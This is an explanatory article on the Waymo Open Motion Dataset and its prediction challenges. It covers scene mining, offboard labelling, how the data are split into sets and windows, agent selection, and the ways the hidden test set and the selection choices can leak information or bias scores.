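# The Waymo Open Motion Dataset and its motion prediction challenge: what the benchmark measures, and what its hidden test set means for reproducibility

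## What is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and what does its challenge ask a model to do?

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a public collection of 103,354 recordings of road traffic, each 20 seconds long. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, released it in March 2021 for research on motion forecasting, which means predicting where nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists will go. Waymo's cars made the recordings in six US cities. The company also runs a competition on the data, called the motion prediction challenge. A model receives one second of traffic and a map of the road, and has to forecast where selected road users will be over the next eight seconds.

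Waymo does not publish what happened next in the test scenes that decide the competition. Researchers upload their forecasts, and Waymo's server compares them with the recorded outcomes and posts the scores on a public leaderboard. Keeping the outcomes hidden makes it hard to fit a model to them, but it also means that nobody outside the company can recompute a test score from the published data.

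Each 20-second recording, sampled ten times a second, is called a *segment*. A vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in a segment is an *agent*, and the sequence of an agent's positions, headings, speeds and box sizes is its *track*. The motion data consist mainly of tracks and maps. Raw sensor recordings are in a sister collection, the Perception Dataset, which has only 2,030 segments. Waymo's *About* page groups both, along with a third dataset for end-to-end driving, under the name Waymo Open Dataset.

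### Why a self-driving car needs forecasts

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so a plan based only on where other road users are now is soon out of date. When it announced the dataset, Waymo said a driver has to judge, for example, whether a pedestrian means to cross, whether a car at the kerb is parked or about to pull out, and whether a speeding vehicle will stop at a stop sign. In *MotionLM*, Waymo researchers Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) call reliable forecasting a critical component of safe planning.

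Predicting motion is often easy. Most vehicles drive straight ahead at a steady speed, as Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) note in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced the dataset. Merges, lane changes and unprotected turns (turns across oncoming traffic that no signal is holding back) are harder to predict because what one agent does depends on another. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle waits for a pedestrian to clear the crosswalk before it turns. In another, a vehicle pulls out onto a street only after an approaching car has slowed and begun to turn off. A model that looked only at the waiting vehicle would have little information about what it would do next.

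Even a perfect observer could not always predict which path an agent will take. Suppose a car approaches a junction in a lane that allows both going straight and turning right, and its driver has not braked or signalled. Both futures fit everything visible so far. A model trained to minimize average error and limited to one prediction tends to predict a path between the two, across the corner of the pavement, that no driver would choose. Ettinger and colleagues describe the future as "inherently stochastic and multi-modal", meaning that chance plays a part in it and the likely outcomes fall into separate clusters. Most forecasting models therefore output several paths, each with a weight.

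The recording, however, contains only the future that happened. If the car went straight, a sensible forecast of a right turn won't match the recording, and the benchmark's scores don't distinguish it from a foolish one.

### One test case, from input to output

Waymo cuts the segments into *windows* of 9.1 seconds. Each window has 91 samples: 10 from the past, 1 for the current moment, and 80 from the future. For the test windows, Waymo publishes the first 11 samples and withholds the 80 future samples, so a model's input covers one second of motion.

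For each agent and each of those 11 samples, the file gives the centre, length, width and height of a three-dimensional box around the agent, along with the agent's heading and velocity. A flag marks samples with no measurement because the agent was out of sensor range or blocked from view. The file also includes a track for the Waymo car that made the recording and identifies which track it is.

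The tracks come with a map made up of lines and polygons for lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs. The map also distinguishes between types of lane boundary, such as a broken white line and a double yellow one. A separate record gives the state of each traffic light at each time step and the lane it controls. All positions are in metres, on axes that point east, north and up, from an arbitrary origin that changes from scene to scene. According to Waymo's *Motion* page, the technical description of the data, the company later added lidar points (laser measurements of the surroundings) and camera data (in a compressed numerical form instead of images) for the first second of each window. Entrants in the motion prediction challenge may use or ignore these additions.

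The window also marks up to eight agents as *tracks to predict*, the ones whose predictions count toward the score. For each of them, the model returns up to six paths, each with a confidence value and exactly 16 positions, one every half second. The confidence values need not add up to one, since the scoring uses only their order. For the car at the junction, a model might predict three paths straight ahead at different speeds, two right turns of different sharpness and one stop before the line, with the highest confidence on going straight. With eight agents and six paths each, a full prediction for one window has 48 paths and 768 positions.

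The input gives ten positions a second, but the model's output must give two. The first predicted position must be for half a second after the current moment, and the output must not include the current position. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page has a prominent warning about this. A team that started its list with the current position would shift the whole path by half a second, which is about 7 metres at 50 km/h.

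### Training, validation and test sets

Like most machine-learning benchmarks, this one splits its data into three parts. The *training set*, 70% of the data, contains the full windows, and training adjusts the model until its forecasts come close to the recorded futures. The *validation set*, another 15%, also includes the futures. Researchers use it during development to check how the model does on scenes it has not learned from and to choose between versions. The last 15% is the *test set*, which is used for the final grade.

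The *ground truth* is the recorded future against which a forecast is scored. The term is slightly too strong here, because the tracks were produced from the sensor recordings by software rather than by hand. Anyone can download the ground truth for the training and validation windows, but only Waymo has it for the test windows, which makes them a *hidden test set*. Teams upload their forecasts to Waymo's *evaluation server*, which limits how often they may submit and computes the scores. The *leaderboard* is the public table of the results.

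A validation score and a test score are therefore different kinds of evidence, even when a paper prints them side by side. Anyone who has a model's forecasts can recompute its validation score, but the test score can only come from the server.

### Marginal and joint prediction

In the task described so far, the model forecasts each agent separately, which is called *marginal prediction*. It can still take neighbouring agents into account, since its input includes every agent's track, but its output doesn't specify which of one car's six predicted paths go with which of another car's.

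Suppose two cars meet at a merge and each is equally likely to go first. A correct marginal forecast gives each car a 50% chance of going and a 50% chance of yielding. A planner that multiplies these probabilities gets a 25% chance that both cars go and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait. Real drivers nearly always work out who goes first, so the combined forecast is badly wrong even though the forecast for each car is correct. *INT2* (2023), a paper presenting another dataset of interacting traffic, also argues that separate forecasts for two interacting agents may have them collide, which is of little use to the software that plans the car's route.

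*Joint prediction* forecasts the agents together. In Waymo's second task, described on its *Interaction Prediction* page, a model makes up to six joint predictions for two interacting agents. Each contains one path per agent, again with 16 positions, and one confidence value for the pair. For the merge, a model can now predict "A first, then B" and "B first, then A" without including the collision. A joint prediction counts as correct only if it is right about both agents.

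A marginal model's predictions can be combined into pairs for the joint task. Six paths for each of two agents give 36 possible pairs, which Ettinger and colleagues ranked by the product of the two probabilities, keeping the best six. The product treats the agents as independent, which is the mistake in the merge example. In a small experiment, they also tested whether training for pairs from the start does better. They compared two versions of a simple recurrent neural network, neither with access to the map or the traffic lights, on interacting vehicles from the validation data. They measured the average distance between the true paths and the closest predicted pair.

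| Forecast length | Marginal training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.65 m | 0.65 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.66 m | 1.59 m |
| 8 seconds | 4.16 m | 3.81 m |

The joint version has no advantage at three seconds and an advantage of about 8% at eight, which fits the idea that interaction takes time to show in the paths. But the experiment used only one weak model, and the joint version scored slightly lower on a precision measure at five seconds. Ettinger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

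### How large the dataset is

The 103,354 segments of 20 seconds add up to 574 hours, or more than 20 million time steps. The recordings come from San Francisco, Mountain View, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Detroit and Seattle. They cover 1,750 km of road, counting each stretch once. Ettinger and colleagues measured this by dividing the ground into 25-metre cells and counting the cells that a Waymo car had entered. Many scenes are crowded, and about 46% have more than 32 agents. Waymo chose the scenes by searching a far larger store of recordings for interesting encounters, so they are not a random sample of driving.

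Ettinger and colleagues compared their dataset with four earlier ones. Their figures give the position in 2021:

| | Lyft Level 5 | nuScenes | Argoverse | INTERACTION | Waymo Open Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 170,000 | 1,000 | 324,000 | not applicable | 104,000 |
| Length of a segment | 25 s | 20 s | 5 s | not applicable | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,118 h | 5.5 h | 320 h | 16.5 h | 574 h |
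| Distinct road | 10 km | not given | 290 km | not given | 1,750 km |
| Cities | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Forecast length | 5 s | 6 s | 3 s | 3 s | 8 s |
| Kinds of agent to predict | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Tracks | 53.4 million | 4,300 | 11.7 million | 40,000 | 7.64 million |

Waymo's dataset stood out from the other four for its variety of roads and longer forecasts, and it was the only one that came with a way of scoring joint predictions. It was not the largest by every measure. Lyft's had nearly twice the hours, but all from 10 km of road in a single city, and Argoverse had three times as many segments, each five seconds long. Waymo drew up this comparison, and a few of the figures for the other datasets are estimates or come from private correspondence, but the gaps in road distance are too wide for that to matter much.

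Counts of tracks are a poor yardstick, because a track can be very short. Lyft's lasted 1.8 seconds on average and Waymo's about 7.

The 2021 paper reports 7.64 million tracks, while Waymo now advertises 10.8 million objects with tracking IDs, for the same number of segments and the same 574 hours. Neither source explains the difference. The paper probably counted only the training set, since 7.64 million is 71% of 10.8 million and the training set is 70% of the data. The paper also notes that at least the average track length comes from the training segments only.

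### The challenges from 2021 to 2026

"Challenge" can mean either an annual contest with prizes and a closing date, or the task and its leaderboard, which stay open after the contest ends. Waymo launched both tasks as contests along with the dataset in March 2021, calling them motion prediction (marginal) and interaction prediction (joint), with $15,000 for the winner of each.

After that, Waymo no longer ran the two contests in the same year. Waymo (2022) kept motion prediction the next year and left out interaction prediction. It did the same in 2023, when entrants could use lidar data for the first time, as Waymo announced in *Driving Research Forward* (2023). Waymo (2024) ran motion prediction again the following spring and added camera data. Waymo (2025) then brought back interaction prediction as one of four contests, held from 31 March to 22 May 2025, and dropped marginal motion prediction.

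Waymo held no formal contest in 2026, but it describes the leaderboards as "fully active" on its *Challenges* page and invites researchers to keep submitting. The current leaderboard for marginal prediction opened on 18 March 2024. Joint prediction uses the 2025 leaderboard, and its older leaderboards from 2021 and 2024 are on separate pages.

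## How were the driving scenes collected, labelled and divided?

To build the dataset, Waymo searched its driving logs for encounters between road users, used software to draw a box around each agent in the recordings, and split the segments into training, validation and test sets. Its choices at each stage affect what a benchmark score means.

### Searching the logs for encounters

"Most day-to-day driving is uneventful", Waymo wrote when it released the data, and uneventful driving is of little use for training a forecasting model. Ettinger and colleagues report that Waymo's researchers searched for more useful segments by writing *predicates*, short statements that a computer can check against recorded tracks. One example is "agent A changed lanes at time t". Another is that agents A and B crossed paths with a certain time gap and difference in heading. The researchers combined predicates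 in database queries to find more complicated events, and ran these queries over a store of driving data orders of magnitude larger than the published dataset.

They searched for nine kinds of encounter between two agents:

- merges
- lane changes
- unprotected turns
- left turns at intersections
- right turns at intersections
- encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle
- encounters between a cyclist and a vehicle
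- agents coming very close to each other
- encounters with high accelerations

The dataset marks the two agents that matched the query, and their encounter happens near the middle of the segment, about 10 seconds in.

Some earlier datasets also favoured eventful traffic. Argoverse was sampled more heavily where there were lane changes, turns or intersections. INTERACTION covers a small number of hand-picked places and times, such as roundabouts and rush hours. Waymo's approach requires a very large log, but it can find an encounter on any road where one of the company's cars was present.

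Because of the searches, the dataset also does not show how often each kind of encounter happens on the road. At least one pedestrian appears in 57% of the scenes and at least one cyclist in 16%, and 11% of the scenes have more than 64 agents. Ettinger and colleagues do not report how common each kind of encounter was in the full log, or how many segments each query supplied. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot reweight the data to resemble ordinary driving.

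The queries can also bias a model's forecasts, because they use the whole recording, including what happened after the moment when the model has to make its forecast. Suppose that on real roads one in twenty cars that drift towards a lane line goes on to change lanes. A search for completed lane changes picks out that one car and passes over most of the other nineteen. In the resulting data, the same drift might come before a lane change half the time. A model trained on these segments would overestimate the chance of a lane change on an ordinary road, but its test score wouldn't suffer, because Waymo selected the test segments in the same way. Only two agents in a scene had to match the query. The rest were included because they were nearby, which reduces the effect.

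Waymo notes that the recording car's tracks sometimes record a person's driving and sometimes that of Waymo's own software, and that the data don't mark which is which.

### Labelling the recordings after the drive

The dataset needed a box around every visible agent, ten times a second, across 574 hours of driving. Ettinger and colleagues considered labelling by hand too expensive. Most earlier motion datasets used tracks that the car's own software computed while driving. That software has to run in real time and can use only what the sensors have recorded so far, so its boxes can jump about, and it may split one object into two tracks or merge two objects into one.

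Waymo instead used *offboard labelling*, which means running the labelling software after the drive. The software can then use larger models, and later frames as well as earlier ones. If a parked van is half hidden at first and fully visible four seconds later, the software can use the later view to estimate the van's length in the earlier frames.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, describe the system, which Waymo developed. It works from lidar alone, in three steps:

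1. **Detection.** A neural network looks for objects in each frame. It receives the current laser scan together with the four before it, corrected for the car's own movement. It processes the scene at ten different rotations and combines the results.
2. **Tracking.** A second program links the boxes that belong to the same object. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's next position and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement.
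3. **Refinement.** The system collects all the laser points and boxes for one object over its whole track, and uses them to redraw the boxes.

The refinement step uses a simple classifier to separate parked vehicles from moving ones, with more than 99% accuracy. For a parked vehicle, the system merges the laser points from every frame into one dense cloud and fits a single box, which stops the box from jittering. For a moving vehicle, it fits a new box in each frame, using the laser points from two frames on either side and the sequence of boxes up to five seconds on either side. It treats all pedestrians as moving, since even those who stand still tend to move their arms and heads.

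Qi and colleagues measured how much more accurate the refined boxes were when the refinement could use later frames as well as past ones. They counted a box as accurate if its *intersection over union* (IoU) with a human-drawn box was more than 0.7. IoU is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. With the whole track available, 82.3% of the boxes for stationary vehicles were accurate, compared with 77.6% when the refinement could use only past frames. For moving vehicles, the figures were 85.7% and 84.3%. But a forecasting model's input comes from the same refined tracks as the labels, so it draws on later frames that a car on the road would not yet have.

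Waymo says it trained the labelling model on the Perception Dataset, in which people had drawn the boxes. The company published the method so that others could scrutinize the labels, but they can't repeat the labelling of the motion data, because the refinement step needs laser points from the whole track and Waymo has released them only for the first second of each window.

### Checking the labels against people

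Qi and colleagues at Waymo compared the system with human labellers in a small-scale study. They picked five 20-second segments at random from the validation part of the Perception Dataset, and experienced labellers independently redrew the boxes three times for each segment. Twelve people shared these 15 tasks and labelled about 2,300 object tracks. The researchers then compared both the new human labels and the automatic ones with Waymo's original published labels.

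Ettinger and colleagues measured distance errors in metres on the same five segments and added an onboard detector as a baseline. The table combines both sets of results, all for vehicles. *Average precision* runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a labeller finds more of the true boxes and adds fewer false ones.

| | Human labellers | Offboard system | Onboard baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, IoU above 0.7 | 86.5 | 85.4 | not given |
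| Average precision, IoU above 0.8 | 60.5 | 56.9 | not given |
| The same seen from above, ignoring height | 86.3 | 87.6 | not given |
| Share of the original boxes found | 99.3% | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| Average distance error | 0.185 m | 0.196 m | 0.274 m |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.234 m | 0.272 m | 0.380 m |

The offboard system placed vehicles almost as precisely as people did. Most of its shortfall at the stricter threshold came from wrong heights, which matter little for predicting a path along the ground. The reference is also uncertain, because boxes drawn by different people for the same vehicle had an average IoU of only 0.81, falling from 0.86 within 30 metres to 0.73 beyond 50 metres. An average error of about 20 cm is therefore close to the smallest this comparison could have detected.

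The system did miss more vehicles than human labellers, 6.5% of the boxes against 0.7%. The distance errors cover only the boxes that each labeller found, so a system that skips difficult vehicles can look more precise than it is. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues warn against comparing the errors directly.

The study is also narrow. Its five segments amount to 100 seconds of driving, and the comparison with human labellers leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. Those five segments came from the same collection as the system's training data, whereas the motion dataset's segments were found by searching for close encounters, where agents probably block the sensors' view of one another more often. The researchers also didn't test the speeds in the tracks, which forecasting models receive as input.

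The comparison may also understate how accurate human labels can be. *DetZero* (2023), a paper about a later offboard system, says the new human labels were made from single frames and the original ones from several, but Qi and colleagues say the labellers followed the original protocol. If *DetZero* is right, people with access to the whole recording would have done better and been harder to match. The study supports the claim that offboard labels are much better than onboard ones, but it is weak evidence that they are as good as human labels throughout the motion data.

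### Dividing the segments by car and day

Waymo assigned each segment to the training, validation or test set by hashing a piece of text that contained the recording date and the car's identity. A *hash* is a function that turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Waymo divided the range of possible numbers among the three sets in the ratio 70:15:15.

Segments with the same date and car get the same number, so everything one car recorded on one day ends up in the same set. Recordings from one drive can be very similar, because a car may pass the same roadworks twice in an hour or wait in one traffic jam for several segments. If Waymo had assigned segments one by one, a model could have been trained on one part of a traffic jam and tested on the next.

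However, the rule doesn't separate different cars on the same day. Two Waymo cars at one junction could record the same encounter from two sides, and their segments could fall into different sets. The rule also doesn't separate places. A car that drives down the same street on Monday and Tuesday gets a different number each day, so the street can appear in both the training set and the test set.

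The division seems to have stayed the same since 2021. The release history on Waymo's download page, which runs to version 1.3.1 (October 2025), lists additions such as lidar and new map features but no change to the sets.

### Cutting the segments into windows

After dividing the segments, Waymo cut windows of 9.1 seconds from them at fixed starting times:

| Set | Start of each window, in seconds | Windows per segment |
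|---|---|---|
| Training | 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 7 |
| Validation and test | 0, 5, 10 | 3 |
| Interactive validation and interactive test | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |

Neither the 2021 paper nor Waymo's description of the data gives the total number of windows. If the shares were exact and every segment yielded all its windows, there would be about 506,000 training windows and about 46,500 in each of the other four sets. The full 20-second training segments are also available.

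Windows from the same segment overlap. For example, a window covering 0 to 9.1 seconds and one covering 5 to 14.1 seconds share 4.1 seconds, or 41 samples. Windows that start one second apart, as in the interactive sets, share 8.1 of their 9.1 seconds.

The 46,500 test windows come from about 15,500 segments, and segments from the same drive resemble one another, so the windows are not independent. An error margin that treats them as independent will be too small. Because windows overlap, researchers who make their own test set by dividing the validation windows at random would also put parts of the same 20-second segment on both sides of the split.

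The overlap exposes a little of the hidden test set. The test window that starts at 5 seconds has 11 published samples, from 5.0 to 6.0 seconds, which fall within the withheld future of the window that starts at 0. For any agent visible in both, the later window's published input therefore includes three of the 16 positions that a model must predict in the earlier one. Each scene has its own coordinate origin, so the positions don't match directly, but someone could pair the windows by the shape of their maps. The last two seconds of every forecast would still be hidden. This weakness follows from the starting times alone, and is not evidence that any entrant has exploited it.

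The starting times also determine how much of the mined encounter a model has to predict. The encounter happens about 10 seconds into the segment, and the current moment in each window comes one second after the window starts. In the standard test set, only the window that starts at 5 seconds requires the model to predict the encounter, which is then about four seconds ahead. The forecast in the window that starts at 0 ends at 9 seconds, before the encounter, and in the window that starts at 10 the encounter is already in the past. In the interactive sets, the encounter is three to five seconds ahead in all three windows. Six of the seven training windows include the 10-second mark, though in one of them it is part of the input.

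Ettinger and colleagues confirmed that the interactive windows contain more interaction. They trained a model to forecast one agent's path with and without information about what a second agent would do, and measured the difference between the two forecasts by KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73% of agent pairs in the interactive validation set and 48% in the standard one. Both sets come from mined segments, so the result shows the effect of concentrating on the encounter, not how either set compares with everyday traffic.

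### The same streets in training and testing

Repeated streets must be common in the dataset. If we assume the cars averaged 25 km/h, 574 hours of driving would cover about 14,000 km. The dataset covers 1,750 km of distinct road, so the cars would have passed an average stretch about eight times. Neither Waymo's description of the data nor the 2021 paper reports how many test scenes are on streets that also appear in the training scenes.

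A newer dataset, KITScenes Multimodal, has 11.8 hours of driving in the German cities of Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen, and divides its recordings by place instead. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), who present it in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, marked areas with complex road layouts on the map by hand and reserved them for validation and testing. Test scenes are more than 50 metres from any training or validation scene, and training and validation scenes are more than 40 metres apart. The published maps also omit a 60-metre square around each recorded position of the car in the test scenes.

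Without such a rule, many streets could have appeared on both sides of the split. Schwarzkopf and colleagues divided the driven area into 100-metre cells and found that 50% of the cells in Frankfurt, 27% in Karlsruhe and 11% in Sindelfingen contained at least two separate recordings.

Separating the scenes by place has drawbacks. The team had to move 55 scenes into a separate set because they overlapped both the training and the validation areas. The validation set also has more summer recordings than the others, and therefore more dry weather. KITScenes can't yet replace Waymo's benchmark because it lacks labelled tracks of other road users.

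How much a model gains from familiar streets depends on the task. The best evidence comes from end-to-end driving, in which a model plans its own car's path directly from sensor data. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for this task, lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the scenes again by place, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They trained each model once on each division and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither was trained on.

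| Model | Score, original division | Score, division by place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 81.0 | 77.2 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.2 | 89.7 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.5 |

Ego-MLP's only input is the motion of its own car, so it cannot recognize a place, and its small loss roughly indicates how much the two training sets differ in other respects. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive in the original division had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original division also correctly drew roads that no camera could see, evidently because they had memorized the places.

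Poh and colleagues report that Löwens, Funke and Condurache removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop in DrivoR's score on a related benchmark, which partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on real recordings, both models' scores fell by about 11 points in Pittsburgh and by less than one point in other cities. It is not yet known whether the re-rendering explains the difference.

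These results don't apply directly to Waymo's motion prediction challenge, where a model receives the map as input and so gains nothing from memorizing the road layout. It could still learn local traffic patterns, such as which way most cars turn from a particular lane or where people cross outside the crosswalk. Because the coordinate origin changes, the model can't identify a place from coordinates alone, but it could do so from the detailed shape of a junction on the map.

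In the same paper, Poh and colleagues also tested forecasts of other cars. They used nuScenes data to train SparseDrive, a model that detects vehicles, predicts their paths and plans a route. When the scenes were divided by place, the average error of its closest predicted path rose 22%, from 0.620 to 0.756. But its detection and tracking of vehicles also became worse, and its maps much worse, so the forecasting step may not have caused the increase. Waymo's challenge provides the tracks and the map, so models don't have to produce them.

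To measure the effect on Waymo's data, someone would have to divide the labelled segments by place, retrain a forecasting model, and compare it with the original on scenes new to both. This would be laborious for outsiders because the origins change, so they would first have to use the maps to work out which segments show the same street.

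## Which road users must be predicted, and how does that choice shape the score?

A busy window can hold more than a hundred agents, but the evaluation server scores forecasts for at most eight of them. Waymo chooses which ones, and it favours agents that turn or change speed over those that go straight at a steady speed.

MetaDrive's *Scenario Description*, a manual page for a driving simulator that can replay Waymo's data, uses one training window as an example. The window has 211 tracks, one for each of 184 vehicles, 25 pedestrians and 2 cyclists, and only 69 of these agents move. Many tracks cover only part of the window, and 24 of the 25 pedestrians have measurements in 26 or fewer of the 91 samples. A list of eight agents to predict would cover less than 4% of all the agents in this window and about 12% of the moving ones.

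### How Waymo chooses the agents

The dataset lists the agents a model must predict in a field called `tracks_to_predict`. In the standard sets, the field names up to eight agents, including at least two of each type (vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist) where available. Ettinger and colleagues report that Waymo biased the selection towards agents that do not keep a constant velocity or follow a straight path. A random sample would mostly test whether a model can continue a straight line. Their paper gives no formula or thresholds for the selection, so outsiders can only approximate it. In the interactive sets, the field lists only the two agents whose encounter matched Waymo's search criteria.

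Waymo's *tf.Example Format*, which defines one of the dataset's two file formats, warns that a submission will fail unless it covers exactly the listed agents. In the training set, the list is only a suggestion, and researchers may train on any agents.

Two other labels are easy to confuse with this list:

| Label | Agents it marks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `tracks_to_predict` | Up to eight, or two in the interactive sets | Names the agents that count toward the score |
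| `objects_of_interest` | Up to two | Marks a pair that interacts, as an aid to research and training |
| Difficulty level | Each agent in `tracks_to_predict` | Records how easily a simple model predicted the agent |

The difficulty level is based on a simple model, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one step at a time and here extrapolates an agent's motion. A cyclist who turns off alone could be in `tracks_to_predict` and have a high difficulty level without being one of the `objects_of_interest`. Waymo's rankings group agents by type, not difficulty, and the tf.Example format has no field for the difficulty level.

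Waymo's documentation is inconsistent about whether the test windows include `tracks_to_predict`. On its *Motion* page, Waymo first writes that the test and validation sets provide the list, then that the field exists "in the training and validation sets only". Waymo also contradicts itself in the format definition, making the list binding for the training and validation sets and then calling it just a reference in the training set.

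The test windows include the list of objects to predict. Waymo tells entrants in the motion prediction challenge to forecast the objects in each test scenario's `tracks_to_predict` field, and its interaction prediction instructions refer to the same field. Ettinger and colleagues also write that every windowed set contains a list. Entrants could not make a valid submission without one. The phrase "training and validation" in the format definition is probably a slip for "test and validation".

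### The mix of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists

In the standard validation set, a model must forecast at least one pedestrian in 33.5% of the windows and at least one cyclist in 10.4%. It must forecast more than one type of agent in 38.3% of the windows, and all three types in 4.9%. These figures imply that it must forecast at least one vehicle in about 99% of the windows.

Pedestrians are present in 57% of the scenes and cyclists in 16%, so "where available" seems to mean more than being present in the scene. An agent probably has to be visible at the current moment and for long enough afterwards to be worth scoring. Most of the pedestrians in MetaDrive's example would not meet that condition. Part of the gap could also come from counting agents over whole 20-second segments, since a pedestrian who appears in a segment may be missing from some of its windows.

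In the interactive validation set, 77.5% of the pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist. It has no pairs of two pedestrians or two cyclists.

The mix affects the score because Waymo computes each metric separately for the three types and then averages the results. Cyclists therefore make up a third of the score, although only about one window in ten requires a prediction for a cyclist. *SceneDM* (2023), a paper on generating traffic scenes, counts 44,097 windows in the standard validation set, so all the cyclist results come from about 4,600 of them. The number of different cyclists may be lower, since up to three windows come from the same segment. A small improvement on cyclists can raise a model's overall score as much as the same improvement on vehicles, but it is measured on far fewer cases.

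### Do the agents in the interactive pairs affect each other?

Ettinger and colleagues used *conditional behaviour prediction*, a method that Tolstaya and colleagues published in 2021, to compare forecasts made with and without knowledge of a second agent's future. The conditional forecast for agent B takes agent A's true path over the next eight seconds as an extra input.

Ettinger and colleagues built the model from an LSTM that also received the map, the traffic lights and information about how the agents relate to one another. The model was given the true future of a randomly chosen agent in 95% of the training examples but not in the other 5%, so a single model learned to forecast both with and without that information. It predicted six paths per agent.

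If P is the forecast made with A's path and Q the forecast made without it, the KL divergence between them is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all possible outcomes x. Suppose that without A's path, the model gives B equal chances of going first or yielding at a merge. Given a path in which A goes first, it raises the chance that B yields to 95%. The divergence is then 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.5), or about 0.49. If the model were certain that B would yield, the divergence would be about 0.69, the maximum for this example.

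The values that Ettinger and colleagues measured are far higher:

| KL divergence | Pairs in the interactive validation set | Pairs in the standard validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 73% | 48% |
| Above 50 | 45% | 28% |

Values this high must come partly from the exact positions along a path, not only from a choice such as going or yielding. But they don't require a large change in the prediction. Suppose the model describes each of the 80 future positions by a separate bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre. Moving every curve by half a metre adds 0.125 per position, or 10 in total. A pair can therefore pass the lower threshold because A's path gives slightly more information about B's speed.

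A high divergence also doesn't prove that A influenced B. Two cars waiting at a red light will both set off when it turns green, so the movement of one helps predict the movement of the other even if the drivers ignore each other. This may partly explain why the divergence exceeds 10 for nearly half the pairs in the standard set. Ettinger and colleagues write that conditioning "makes little difference" in that set, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

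The two columns also count different kinds of pairs. An interactive window has one pair, which gives two forecasts to compare (A's effect on B and B's on A). A standard window with eight listed agents has 56 such combinations if all of them count, and many will involve agents on opposite sides of a junction. The comparison supports the claim that the searches found pairs whose agents affect each other more than a typical pair of listed agents does, but it doesn't show that a standard window contains less interaction overall.

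A cruder check supports the same conclusion. Ettinger and colleagues moved each agent forward at its current velocity and counted how often its box overlapped the recorded box of another agent. If steady motion would have led to a collision, someone in the real scene probably reacted. The share of vehicles with an overlap was 38.4% in the standard validation set and 44.2% in the interactive one. For cyclists it rose from 22.3% to 27.0%, and for pedestrians it hardly changed (29.8% and 30.6%). Some of these overlaps will not reflect interaction, since a car projected straight ahead at a bend may hit a parked one.

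### Scores describe harder agents than average traffic

The same constant-velocity forecast shows how strongly Waymo selected the agents in the standard sets. For listed vehicles in the standard validation set, it was an average of 11.0 metres from the true path over eight seconds, and it missed the true final position in 95% of cases. It would do much better in ordinary traffic, where many vehicles are parked or moving steadily.

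In MetaDrive's example window, 132 of the 184 vehicles do not move. If the constant-velocity forecast were exactly right for those and off by 11 metres on average for the other 52, its average error over all the vehicles would be about 3 metres, even though its forecasts for the moving cars had not improved. An error measured on Waymo's list therefore can't be read as the error a self-driving car would make on the road users around it, and a low error over all agents may be a poor guide to the error on the ones that turn.

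Scores are lower still on the interactive sets, partly because a joint prediction has to be right about both agents. Ettinger and colleagues' best-equipped LSTM missed 25% of listed vehicles in the standard validation set and 66% of vehicle pairs in the interactive one. If it missed each vehicle in a pair 25% of the time, independently of the other, it would still miss 44% of pairs. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the low scores to the joint requirement, the greater difficulty of the mined agents, and their own method of assembling pairs from separate forecasts.

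The constant-velocity forecast helps to separate these causes. It gives only one path per agent, so its joint distance error is the average of the two agents' errors. For vehicle pairs that error was 10.3 metres, slightly less than the 11.0 metres for vehicles in the standard set. By this measure, vehicles in interactive pairs depart no further from steady motion than those in the standard set, but they could still be harder to predict because their movement depends on another road user.

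### What being on the list reveals

Waymo's selection rule probably reveals a little about the motion that models must predict. Ettinger and colleagues do not state outright that the selection used the withheld samples, but one second of past motion is rarely enough to tell whether an agent will follow a straight path. If Waymo judged the paths by what happened next, an agent's presence on the published list makes a turn or a change of speed more likely. This effect is inferred from the rule, not measured.

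The list would then add to the bias from searching the logs for encounters. If, for example, 2% of cars standing at a kerb pulled out within eight seconds, and Waymo were ten times as likely to list a car that pulled out as one that stayed, about 17% of the listed cars at the kerb would pull out.

A model can pick this up just by training on listed agents, even if it never receives the list as an input. Some published models train this way or come close. *SceneMotion* (2024), which presents a model for joint prediction, reports training with eight agents per scene. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), which adapts components of language models to traffic, feeds its main model only the two to eight agents that Waymo marks because, it says, the other tracks contain too much noise and too many missing values. It also warns that giving the model many more agents when it is used could take it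 outside the conditions it was trained for.

How much a listing reveals about an agent's future should vary from scene to scene. If a window contains one cyclist, the rule about types may put that cyclist on the list whatever happens next, so being listed reveals little. Listing a vehicle chosen from among fifty others reveals more. The interactive sets probably reveal the most, because the two listed agents were chosen for an encounter that happens after the current moment. A published difficulty level would be a further clue, since Waymo can judge how easily a model predicted an agent only by looking at the agent's true future.

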